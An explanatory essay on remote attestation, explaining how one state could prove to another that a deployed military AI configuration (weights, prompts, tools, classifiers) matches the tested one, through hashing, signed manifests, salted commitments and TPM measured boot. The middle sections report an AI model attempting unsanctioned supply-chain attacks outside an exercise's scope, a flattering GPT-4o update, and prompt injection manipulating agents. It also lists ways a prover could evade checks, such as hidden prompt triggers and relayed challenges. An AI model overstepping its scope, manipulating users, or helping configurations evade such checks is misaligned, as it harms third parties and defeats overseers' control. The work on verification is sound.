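# Remote attestation that a deployed AI configuration matches the tested one

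## What one state would be proving to another

Remote attestation lets a computer give a distant party evidence of what software it is running. The computer calculates a short fingerprint of that software, a component in its hardware signs the fingerprint, and the distant party compares it with the value it expected. Companies use remote attestation to keep altered machines off their networks and away from their data. Researchers who study international agreements on AI have taken it up for the harder task of letting one state show another that its deployed AI system is the one the other state tested.

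Suppose state A builds an AI system that reads sensor and intelligence reports and drafts options for its military commanders. State B fears that such a system could set off an attack by itself. A lets B's experts test the system for three weeks, perhaps because A wants to test B's system in return. They find that it never sends an order to a weapons unit without a human officer's confirmation. A then installs a system on its own military network, which B's experts may not enter, and B asks whether it is the same system they tested.

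A small change could make the three weeks of testing worthless. A might train the model further, rewrite the instructions it receives at the start of each session, give it a new tool, or delete the few lines of code that make it wait for the officer. An engineer who installs a routine update may also change the system's behaviour without meaning to. None of these changes would be visible from outside the building. A therefore has to prove that the whole configuration matches the tested one. The configuration is everything that determines how the deployed system computes: the weights (the numbers that the model learned in training), the inference software that runs them, the safeguards, the settings, and the scaffold that supplies the model with prompts, tools, memory and permissions.

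A is the prover, the state trying to show that it is keeping an agreement, and B is the verifier, the state weighing the evidence. Both terms come from *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues. The simplest check would be for B to keep a copy of what it tested and compare it with what A runs. A would refuse, because the copy would give B the model. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political difficulty for some of the agreements they examine.

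A hash solves part of this problem. A hash is a short fixed-length value computed from data, and it changes if any bit of the data changes. The common hash function SHA3-256 gives 256 bits whether the input is a one-page memo or a terabyte of weights. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same output, or to work back from the output to the weights. At the end of the test, experts from both states can hash the configuration together and record the result, *r*, as the reference value, which is the measurement that the tested configuration should produce. When A's machine later loads its software, it hashes what it loads to get a measurement, *m*. If *m* = *r*, the two configurations are identical, bit for bit.

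The number alone proves nothing, because A knows *r* and could send it from any laptop. So the machine has to sign it. A digital signature is a value computed from a message and a private key; anyone with the matching public key can check it, and nobody without the private key can produce it. The private key sits inside a chip and is supposed never to leave it. A could still record one true report on the first day and send it again every month, whatever the machine was running by then. To prevent this B sends a nonce, *n*, a fresh random number, and the chip signs the measurement and the nonce together:

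σ = Sign(private key, *m* ‖ *n*)

where ‖ means that the two values are joined into one message. The values *m*, *n* and σ make up the attestation report. B accepts it if the signature is valid, *m* equals *r*, and *n* is the number B has just sent. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, gives the same three checks for a more peaceful use, in which a research funder has to show an auditor which model scored the applications.

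B also needs evidence that the key belongs to a genuine chip and not to a program that A wrote. Normally the chip's maker provides this by signing a certificate for the chip's public key. The checking ends at the root of trust, the hardware component and key that all the other checks assume are trustworthy.

Even a flawless proof of this kind would show only that the deployed system is the one that was tested. Bicakci states that attestation can certify which model ran and in which environment, but not that the model's decision was good. If B's experts missed a fault during their three weeks, the deployed system has the same fault and the hashes still match.

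### The roles in RFC 9334

The usual vocabulary for remote attestation comes from *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes most of the internet's technical standards. The document is informational, not a standard, and it separates jobs that are easy to confuse.

| Role in RFC 9334 | What the role involves | Who would fill it |
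|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | A's machine on the military network |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence against reference values | B's experts, or an agency that both states accept |
| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | B's government |
| Endorser, typically the manufacturer | Vouches that the hardware measures and signs properly | The chip's maker |
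| Reference value provider, typically the manufacturer | Supplies the values that the evidence should match | Both states, at the end of the test |

The attester is a machine owned by the state that has to prove its claim. Birkholz and colleagues define roles for the owners of the verifier and the relying party, but not for the owner of the attester, which here is the party under suspicion. Most of their examples concern other dangers. A bank's server might refuse to deal with a computer in an unknown condition, or a network operator might shut out an infected device. In the closest example, a manufacturer wants to hide a machine-learning model from the customer who bought the device, so it releases the decryption key only after the device passes attestation. But that manufacturer made the device and holds something the customer wants, and B may have neither advantage. If A's machine fails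 the check, B has no access to refuse and no key to withhold, so its remedies are diplomatic.

Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust a device on its own premises but not one that somebody else owns. They describe two ways to limit which devices are trusted. An owner can run its own endorser, which vouches only for that owner's devices, or the verifier can store the keys of particular devices and accept no others. The first is of no use to B, which does not own A's machines, but the second might help. B's experts could examine a certain number of machines before A installs them, record each machine's key, and from then on trust only those machines. They would still have to worry about what A does to the machines afterwards.

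The two states must also choose who sees the evidence. B could appraise it directly, without a third party, which would make B both verifier and relying party in the sense of RFC 9334. Alternatively, an agency could appraise it, and RFC 9334 describes two ways to arrange this. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to the agency, receives a result, and presents that result to B. In the background-check model, B receives the evidence and forwards it to the agency. Evidence can include details that identify the system, and A will not want B to have a list of the software on a command network. The passport model therefore seems the better fit for military use, although B would have to trust the agency.

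### Five conditions

The three checks on the attestation report are only part of what B needs. For A's claim to hold in full, five things must be true:

1. The hash covers the whole configuration.
2. The hardware that takes the measurement is honest.
3. The hash of the running configuration matches the hash of the tested one.
4. The report is fresh and comes from the machine in use.
5. No other machine does the work instead.

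Each of these can fail while the others hold. Coverage, for example, fails if the two states hash only the weights. A can then remove the code that waits for the officer and still pass every check, including the signature and the nonce, because that code was never hashed.

The proof fails if the hardware can't be trusted. If A can extract the private key from a chip, or can get the maker to certify a key held outside any chip, it can sign *r* as the value of *m* whatever configuration it is running, and the signature check will still succeed. According to Bicakci, the strength of the evidence depends partly on how much the checking party trusts the hardware vendor. Trusting the vendor may be reasonable for a research funder, but it is much less so for a state whose rival owns the machine and may also have authority over the vendor.

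Whether the hashes match is the only condition that arithmetic can settle, but the comparison is only as reliable as *r*. If B's experts ran their tests on one machine and took the hash from a set of files that A gave them separately, *r* may be the hash of a system that nobody tested. A later match would show only that A is running those files.

A fresh nonce rules out an old recording but does not by itself show which machine answered. A could keep one computer with the tested configuration, forward every challenge from B to it, and run something else in the command centre. Every report would be new, correctly signed and accurate about that one computer. Birkholz and colleagues warn more generally that, without a secure link between evidence and the environment it describes, a verifier can end up accepting claims that originate in a different and more trustworthy environment. A military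 network with no outside connection adds a practical difficulty, since the nonce has to get in and the report has to get out.

The condition that no other machine does the work requires a different kind of evidence. Suppose that everything A's machine reports is true and it answers all of B's challenges, but the officers take their advice from a second system. The first machine's report contains no information about the second. B would need evidence that A has no such system, which a signature cannot provide.

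All five conditions must hold, so moderate confidence in each gives B rather little confidence in all of them together. If B gave each condition a 90% probability and treated them as independent, the probability that all five hold would be only about 59% (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The figure is illustrative, and the conditions are probably not independent, because a state that intends to cheat will choose the one that is easiest to break. B would do better to look for the weakest condition than to average over all five.

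### Declared and undeclared systems

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for RAND, an American research institute, divides the verification of AI agreements in general into two goals, which match the honest machine and the one down the corridor. The first is to verify that the *declared* uses of AI computing, those that a state reports itself, comply with the rules. This means checking that models and their outputs were produced as the state claims, and that evaluation results hold. The second is to verify that there are no *undeclared* uses, which means accounting for all the work of the known data centres and making sure that nobody has hidden others.

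Remote attestation can help B with coverage, matching and freshness on a machine that A declares and presents for checking, provided the hardware is trustworthy. It cannot find machines or clusters that A doesn't declare. Baker and colleagues look to other sources to find those, including whistleblowers, interviews with staff, national intelligence and an accounting of how much computing each data centre does.

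Those sources may not cover small enough systems for the case of A and B. Baker and colleagues limit their study to large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of AI chips in use for several months. A system that advises one headquarters might run on a few servers. Some methods for finding hidden computing are even less sensitive. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres, including satellite images and monitoring of electricity use. They concede that rough energy measurements may catch only large violations, so such measurements could miss a rack of servers in a defence ministry, even if it matters greatly to B.

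Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they rate the prospects as very limited today and still limited after the same five years. The system in the example falls between these cases because it runs on servers, which makes verification easier, but is used for military work, which makes it harder. Baker and colleagues judge that states could probably circumvent the technical methods, both those built into chips and those attached to them, until research has made substantial progress. They add that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been stress-tested.

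No agreement in force appears to call for such a proof from any state. The US-China AI dialogue announced in September 2026 is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports terms that add a channel for AI incidents but no verification. In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, which is close to the rule that B's experts tested for. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor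 compliance.

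## Reducing an AI configuration to a signed hash

The proof covers only the parts of the system that the two states decide to hash, so the list of parts needs as much care as the cryptography.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes a model, which a hash of its weights can identify, from an agent, which is one deployment of the model with its own system prompt and tool permissions. Two deployments of the same weights count as the same model even if they behave differently. B's experts tested an agent, so a hash of the weights alone doesn't fully identify what they tested. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) defines the configuration more broadly, as any component that may materially affect the behaviour under evaluation, including the hardware and the software that routes requests to machines.

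### What goes on the list

The weight files come first. Further training changes them, and so does quantisation, which rounds each weight to fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller hardware. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the file to a quarter of its size. A quantised copy usually behaves much like the original, but not exactly. Neither it nor a retrained model matches the original hash, so the hash can't show which change was made. B should therefore test the 4-bit copy if that is what A intends to deploy.

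Engineers can also alter a model without touching its main weight file by adding an adapter, a small second set of weights. In the common low-rank form, the software uses W + UV in place of a weight matrix W, where U and V are narrow matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. U and V with a width of 16 hold about 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many. The main weight file's hash would still match, so the adapter needs its own entry.

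The tokenizer converts text into the numbered pieces that the model processes, and converts the model's output back into text. The file is small and easy to forget, but if someone swapped two of its entries, the model could output the number for "hold" and the officer's screen would show "fire".

The inference engine is the program that runs the weights, and it has at least as much control over the output as they do. A modified engine could skip part of the model or replace certain answers. The engine relies on GPU code, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the AI chips. Even innocent changes to this code can alter the output, because computers round as they add. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. New GPU code may add the same numbers in a different order. If two candidate words are almost tied, the rounding can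 decide which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer depends on that word.

Sampling settings control how the system picks each word from the model's scores. The main one is the temperature, T. If the model gives word *i* a score *zᵢ*, the probability of choosing it is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If the worse of two candidates has a probability of 1% at T = 1, its probability at T = 2 is about 9%. Changing one digit in a settings file could therefore make behaviour that B's experts saw once in a hundred trials nine times as common. Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that reproducing a sampled answer exactly requires the model, the settings, the state of the random number generator and a fixed numerical pipeline. B needs only the same range of behaviour, not the same sentences, so it can let the random numbers vary provided that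 the manifest fixes how the system uses them.

The remaining parts surround the model. The system prompt contains its standing instructions. Tool definitions describe the functions the model can call, such as a map search, while permissions determine whether a call goes through. A could leave the definition of an order-drafting tool unchanged but give the system's account permission to send orders. Permissions are often stored on a separate identity server, outside the files that most people would regard as the AI system. Retrieval data are the documents that the scaffold searches and copies into the prompt, so replacing one assessment of B's missile doctrine could change the advice as much as rewriting the prompt would. Safety classifiers are separate models that screen requests and answers, blocking anything that scores above a threshold. If A raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, nearly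 everything passes, even though the classifier's weights are unchanged.

### Two cases from 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, provides an unusually clear measurement of how much the scaffold matters. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, and ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, ran Astra on them with two different harnesses. A harness is the scaffold that a tester puts around a model. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and used compaction, OpenAI's method for condensing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

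| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses' best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from runs at different effort levels, but the gap between the harnesses is large at every level. The table also shows that the effect of effort depends on the harness. Changing the effort level moves the score by up to 45 points under the Standard harness and by about 3 under the Provider Adapter harness. A tester who varied effort only under the Provider Adapter harness would conclude that it hardly matters, which is wrong for the Standard harness.

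OpenAI had already traced the cause in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the same conclusion. This is worrying for B because its experts could test A's model in a scaffold with poor memory, conclude that it cannot plan over long periods, and later receive confirmation that the weights match exactly, even though the deployed system can.

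Safeguards probably make a comparable difference, although the evidence is less direct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises with its cyber classifiers, which OpenAI designed to block hacking, turned off. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, report that Astra tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project outside the scope of the exercise in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra typically picked a project whose name matched a component of the target's software, because malicious code there would let it solve the exercise.

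Ordinary users get a different system. The Next Web (2026) reports that the released Astra refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits and that safety systems can halt work that resembles offensive hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own tests of attempts to talk it into forbidden cyber assistance. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of what they saw. But they tested Astra before its release and did not repeat the runs with the classifiers on, so these figures don't measure the classifiers' effect.

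In a cleaner comparison from the same study, Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often provoked the behaviour and added one line to the instructions, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks on outside targets fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The added line accounts for the difference, and a hash of the weights would not cover it.

Behaviour can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it considers higher risk, and The Next Web reports that vetted security teams will get a version that refuses less. A military system that worked the same way could be cautious with the accounts B's experts used and much less cautious with those of A's commanders. The configuration should therefore include the list of accounts and the rules that sort them.

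AISI switches safeguards off to learn what a model can do if they fail. It did so again in a test it reported in December 2026, in which Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a hardened simulated company network. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that the institute had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 and that the released version had stricter safeguards. If B's experts test both the system without safeguards and the system that A may deploy, they will need a separate manifest for each.

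### From 1,024 chunks to one hash

Suppose the weights take up 1,024 gigabytes. One could hash them in a single pass, but a hash tree is more useful, because it allows someone to check one piece without the others. The experts split the weights into 1,024 chunks of one gigabyte and hash each chunk with SHA3-256. They then join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair:

leaf = H(0 ‖ chunk)

parent = H(1 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

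The 1,024 leaves give 512 parents, those give 256, and the tenth round leaves a single hash, the root. Changing any bit of any chunk changes the root. The leading 0 and 1 stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a chunk of data.

To prove that a chunk belongs to the tree, the prover supplies the chunk and ten hashes, starting with the hash of the neighbouring chunk, then that of the neighbouring pair, and so on up towards the root. The checker hashes the chunk, joins the result to the first supplied hash, and hashes them together, then repeats this with each remaining hash in turn. If the final value equals the root, the chunk is genuine and in the right place. The ten hashes total only 320 bytes.

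This helps when a model is too large for one machine, because each machine can load its own share of the chunks and check them against the root without reading the rest. The deployed machines have to hash every chunk they load, because a few random samples could easily miss a change. If A altered one of the 1,024 chunks and B checked ten at random, B would have about a 1% chance of finding it. The hashing also has to happen on A's premises, because each chunk that B received would reveal about a thousandth of the model.

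The other parts are smaller. The experts hash the adapters, tokenizer, inference engine, GPU code, sampling settings, system prompt, tool definitions with their permissions, retrieval data, classifiers with their thresholds, and whatever scaffold code remains. With the root of the weights, that makes eleven hashes. They write these into a manifest, one line for each part with its name and hash, and hash the manifest itself:

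*r* = H(manifest)

The value *r* is the reference value from the earlier example. It now stands for the whole list, and changing any part of the list changes *r*.

The states have to agree on the exact format of the manifest, since an extra space or a different order of lines would give a different hash for the same system. The machine must also refuse to load any program, adapter or prompt that the manifest does not list. Otherwise A could add a twelfth part without changing the eleven listed ones, and the hash would still match.

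### What a signature adds

A hash doesn't identify who produced the manifest or agreed to it, and anyone who can alter the manifest can calculate a new hash for it. A signature on the manifest addresses both problems.

Software developers already do something similar with AI models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a specification and a tool for model signing. The tool hashes every file in a model's folder, writes the hashes into a manifest, signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file. A user who downloads the model can check that the files are complete and come from the publisher. The tool works with Sigstore, an open-source project that lets developers sign without having to protect a signing key for years. A developer logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate for a key that lasts only minutes, signs, and records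 the signature in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. Anyone can search the log for signatures made in their own name.

Two rival states would be unlikely to record a command system in a public log or rely on a commercial login. The OpenSSF tool also accepts ordinary long-term keys, which would suit them better. Both states could sign the manifest at the end of the test, so that neither A, which presented the system, nor B, which tested it, could later claim that the test had covered a different one.

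These signatures serve a different purpose from the signature in the attestation report. The two governments sign the manifest once to record what they agreed on, while the chip signs a measurement each time B sends a nonce, to show what a machine has loaded. The manifest signatures don't show what is running, because a machine can store a correctly signed model and run something else.

### Hiding a prompt that a rival could guess

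Hashing conceals a terabyte of secret weights well because nobody can guess them, but it may not conceal a short prompt if someone can guess the parts they don't know. Suppose B's intelligence service has obtained all of A's system prompt except one number, the estimated probability of an incoming attack at which the system recommends dispersing the bombers. B could insert each of the roughly one hundred whole percentages into the text, hash every version and compare the results with the prompt's hash in the manifest. It would find the number in less than a second.

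A can prevent this with a salt, a long random number that it keeps secret and hashes together with the prompt:

C = H(salt ‖ prompt)

The value C is a commitment. With a salt of 256 bits, B would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ salts for each version of the prompt, which no computer can do. A remains bound to the prompt it committed to, because to substitute another it would need to find a different salt and prompt with the same hash. If a dispute arises, A can open the commitment by giving B the salt and the prompt, and B recomputes the hash and compares it with C.

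Other lines need a salt as well as the prompt. Anyone can hash every public release of a common inference engine, or every model whose weights are free to download. B could compare those hashes with A's unsalted ones to learn which version of the engine A runs, then look up its known security faults and plan an attack. It would be safer for A to salt each line with a different number. The deployed machines must then hold the salts to recompute the same commitments, and B must never see the salts.

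A commitment fixes the prompt without showing B what it contains, so B would not know if the prompt included an instruction to stop waiting for the officer's confirmation after 1 March. Tests in January would not trigger that instruction, and the hashes would still match in April. As a compromise, A could divide the prompt into sections with separate commitments, then open the sections that govern orders and confirmation and keep those about its bombers closed.

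### Parts that do not stay fixed

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed configuration, as a laboratory might have. A real command system receives new reports every minute, keeps notes, calls other computers and needs repairs. If each of these changes altered the measurement, the system would fail B's check on its first day.

The states must choose one of three rules for each part of the configuration. They can freeze the part, so that any change causes a mismatch. They can hash the program that makes the changes and accept whatever it produces. Or they can allow a change only after B has tested the new version. The right choice depends on which behaviour B is worried about.

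Freezing live sensor data would make the system useless, so the practical course is to treat the data as input and hash the code that receives, filters and formats it. But a language model may treat input as instructions. Otsuka and colleagues note that prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text a model reads, can manipulate an agent without changing the underlying model. If the rule requiring an officer's confirmation exists only in the prompt, the model may accept a forged report that the officer has already confirmed the order. If fixed code outside the model blocks every order until the officer presses a key, the report's content does not affect the block. B can therefore tolerate far more change around a property that hashed code enforces than around one that depends on the model's judgement.

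Agent memory is harder, because the system writes it for its own later use. The simplest rule is to wipe it at the start of each session and return to a hashed starting state, at some cost in performance, as the scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest. Alternatively, the machine can keep a running hash of its notes:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ noteₜ)

Here h₀ is the hash of the tested starting state. Each new value depends on all the earlier notes, so nobody can delete or rewrite a note without breaking the chain. A can keep the notes secret and still show, if it has to, that the current memory developed from the tested state. But after six months of notes, the system may behave in ways B's experts never saw, even though every link in the chain is valid.

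The same difficulty affects any rule for updating. Suppose the retrieval store accepts only documents that A's intelligence directorate has signed. Hashing that rule shows that the machine applied it, but B would still have to judge every collection of documents that the rule permits, which is much harder than testing the one collection that existed in January. A little further training of the weights can have effects that nobody predicted, so hashing the training program seems too weak, and retesting is the safer rule.

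If each test lasts three weeks and A updates its system every month, B's experts will spend 36 weeks of the year testing. A complete freeze would avoid this but leave known security faults in place. The simulated company network that Astra broke into had no patches from September 2026 or later, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned afterwards that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A would be right to insist on prompt repairs. The two states might let A patch the operating system on notice, with a new manifest each time, and require a retest for changes to the weights, prompt, permissions or classifiers. If A keeps the old salts for the parts it has not changed, B can see which lines of the manifest are new. Some changes will be hard to classify, such as a security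 patch for the inference engine, which also changes the program that produces the advice.

The manifest covers remote services least well. If A's system sends questions to a model on another network, the manifest can fix the address and the format of the request, but not how the remote machine handles it. Adding the service's version name to the manifest would not be enough. Either A has to include a copy of the service in the configuration, or the remote machine has to produce its own attestation reports.

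### What a version name identifies

Ristea and Mavroudis tested how far one can rely on product names to identify AI systems. They call a claim about a system "bound" if its identifier refers to the same configuration wherever and whenever someone uses the claim. A hash does this by construction, but a product name does it only if the provider never changes the configuration behind it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o without changing its name, and the model became noticeably more flattering to its users. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, but researchers who had evaluated the model shortly before could not tell whether their findings still applied.

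OpenAI also supplied a finer identifier, system_fingerprint, which its documentation describes as identifying the configuration that served a request. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values for six model names. They sent the same prompt from the same account, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side. Requests to gpt-4.1 returned 223 different fingerprints, the most common of which appeared in only 7.2% of responses. Dated versions, which researchers widely treat as fixed, were not much more stable. The most stable, a GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 fingerprints, the most common of which appeared in 18.8% of responses.

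Neither the model's name nor the provider's own fingerprint allowed an outsider to establish that today's system was the same as last month's. The 223 fingerprints don't show that gpt-4.1 behaved in 223 different ways, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprint field covers, and some of the variation may come from moving requests between groups of servers. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend attestation where a provider might conceal a change, and behavioural fingerprints, which identify a model by its answers, for catching unintended drift.

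The variation could also cause problems for A, even if A is honest. A large service may run many slightly different configurations at once, and most of its machines would then fail a check against a single reference value. A could standardise its hardware and software, which should be feasible for a few servers in a headquarters. For a larger system, the states would need a signed list of approved manifests, and B would have to confirm that its test results hold for each one.

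## How measured boot records what a machine started

The manifest specifies what A's machine should load, but B also needs evidence of what it actually loaded. The inference engine can't provide that evidence alone, because software that started earlier could have interfered with it. For example, A could alter the operating system so that it supplies the tested weights when a program hashes them and different weights when the engine runs them. Every hash would match, but the officers would be using another model. The record therefore has to begin with the first code that runs when the machine starts.

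### Secure boot and measured boot

Most servers have secure boot, which blocks unapproved software during startup. They also have measured boot, which lets the software run but records its hash first.

According to the US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), secure boot relies on an allow list and a deny list of certificates and hashes. The firmware, the built-in software that starts a computer, compares each program's signature or hash with these lists and runs the program only if it matches the allow list and not the deny list. Some machines skip part of this checking to start faster.

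These checks protect A against an intruder who plants malicious code on its servers, but they do little to protect B against A. The owner of a machine can change the lists, so A could add its own key and use it to sign an altered operating system, and secure boot would let it run. NSA also points out that secure boot cannot by itself attest its state to an outside party.

Measured boot stores its record in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is a separate security chip or a protected function inside a larger chip, such as the processor. NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) describes the TPM as "an observer by design". It doesn't block anything, so someone has to read the record and decide what to do. This limitation matters little to B, which couldn't stop A's machine anyway.

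The TPM also records secure boot's lists, so B could find out that A had added a key. B should rely on such measurements and not on a message that secure boot is on, which can be wrong. Machines affected by BlackLotus, a malicious program that exploited a flaw in a Windows bootloader, still indicated that secure boot was active and enforcing, although the bootloader had lost access to the lists.

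### From the firmware to the weights

In measured boot, each program hashes the next one before starting it. For A's server, a complete chain would run as follows:

1. A small piece of firmware starts the processor and measures the rest of the firmware.
2. The firmware sets up the memory, disks and other devices, then measures the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system.
3. The bootloader measures the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and the settings it passes to the kernel.
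4. The kernel measures the inference engine and the small loader program that prepares it.
5. The loader measures the weights and the other parts on the manifest.

The first three steps are routine on modern servers, while the last two take extra work.

Nothing measures the first piece of firmware. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry group behind the TPM, calls this starting point "implicitly trusted" in its *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023). If A could rewrite this firmware, A could make it send the TPM the expected hashes and then start whatever A liked, so even a genuine TPM can hold a false record. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024) add in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* that the TPM's supplier can't vouch for this code, because it lies outside the TPM.

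### Why a later program can't erase an entry

The TPM stores measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs), each of which holds a single hash. Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only ask the TPM to extend the register:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

As a toy example, let H be a hash function that joins two two-digit numbers and gives the remainder after division by 97. Suppose the bootloader's measurement is 41, the kernel's is 17 and the inference engine's is 68, and the register starts at 00. Joining 00 and 41 gives 0041, so the register becomes 41. Joining 41 and 17 gives 4117, which leaves a remainder of 43. Joining 43 and 68 gives 4368, which leaves a remainder of 3, so the register ends at 03.

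| What the machine starts | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader (41), kernel (17), engine (68) | 41 | 43 | 03 |
| Bootloader (41), engine (68), kernel (17) | 41 | 94 | 08 |
| Bootloader (41), altered kernel (18), engine (68) | 41 | 44 | 06 |

The first two rows contain the same programs but end in different values. B needs to know the order because a program that runs before the kernel can tamper with it, whereas a program the kernel starts is bound by the kernel's restrictions.

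In the last row, the bootloader measures the altered kernel before running it. The register therefore holds 44 when the kernel gets control, and the kernel has no command to set it back to 43. The kernel could still send a false measurement for the engine. This works with the toy function, because sending 65 instead of 68 gives 4465, which leaves the expected remainder of 3. Finding 65 would take at most 97 guesses. With SHA-256, a common real hash function, finding a match would take around 2²⁵⁶ guesses.

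The altered kernel could also get around the rule if it could clear the register and send 41, 17 and 68 from the beginning. The Trusted Computing Group therefore requires that the TPM reset only when the whole machine does, because a full reset sends the processor back to the first piece of firmware. Software can still reset registers 16 and 23 at any time, as they are meant for debugging and for use by applications. If A's engineers recorded the weights in register 23, a later program could erase the entry and write another.

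Fedorkow and colleagues give the usual allocation of the registers, of which a TPM has between 8 and 24:

| Register | Usual contents |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Firmware and its settings |
| 2 and 3 | Drivers for add-in devices and their settings |
| 4 and 5 | Bootloader and its settings |
| 6 | Measurements specific to the manufacturer |
| 7 | Secure boot's keys and lists |
| 8 and 9 | Measurements that the bootloader takes |
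| 10 | Measurements that the operating system takes |

### How B would check the record

B can tell from a register that holds 06 that something differs from the tested machine, but not what. The machine therefore also keeps an event log, an ordinary file with a line for every measurement. Each line contains the hash and some information about what was hashed.

In the attestation report, the TPM signs the current state of the registers together with B's nonce. B checks the signature and the nonce, then replays the log by starting from zero, extending with each logged hash in order, and comparing the result with the signed value. If A edited the log to show the kernel as 17 instead of 18, the replay would give 03 while the signed register held 06. Because the replay exposes such edits, the log needs no signature of its own. B can then compare each logged hash with the reference values. B should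 rely on the hashes rather than the names beside them, because the replay may not cover the names.

Fedorkow and colleagues distinguish two kinds of register. The firmware, bootloader and kernel start once, in a fixed order, so each of the early registers should have one correct final value, and B needs the log only to find the cause of a mismatch. An operating system starts programs in an order that varies from day to day, so register 10 may never have the same value twice, and B would have to check its log line by line.

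B can't ask for only the relevant lines of the log, because a replay needs every hash that went into the register. Register 10 could have thousands of hashes, and handing them over would give B the list of software that A wants to keep secret. Fedorkow and colleagues suggest that designers might keep rare, important events apart from routine ones. A and B could do this by reserving a register for the AI configuration and extending it once, with the hash of the manifest. The log for that register would then have a single line, *r*.

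The manifest doesn't cover the firmware, bootloader or kernel, so at the end of the test the two states would have to record the early registers' expected values next to *r*. B's experts would also have to examine the kernel, because a kernel that was already supplying two sets of weights during the test would still match its reference value.

### Extending the record to files

Linux can continue the chain of measurements past the kernel with the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). Before a program runs or reads a file covered by IMA's policy, the kernel hashes the file, extends register 10 and adds a line to a log. Whether the kernel measures the model weights depends on the policy. One common built-in policy covers programs, libraries and the files that the administrator account reads. If the inference engine runs under an ordinary account, as good security practice recommends, that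 policy would measure the engine but not the weights.

One hash covers everything on a verified disk image. The Linux version, dm-verity, divides a read-only disk into small blocks, usually of 4 kilobytes, and builds a hash tree over them like the one for the 1,024 chunks of weights. For a terabyte of weights, the tree is about 8 gigabytes. The kernel receives the root of the tree when it starts. Whenever a program reads a block from disk, the kernel checks the block against the root and refuses it if it doesn't match. Engineers can put the root in the kernel's command line, the text of settings that the bootloader passes on. According to *Other Trusted Boot chains*, from the open-source firmware project TianoCore, the widely used bootloader GRUB records that command line in register 8, along with every command GRUB executes. The record then covers the whole image before the kernel reads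 any weights.

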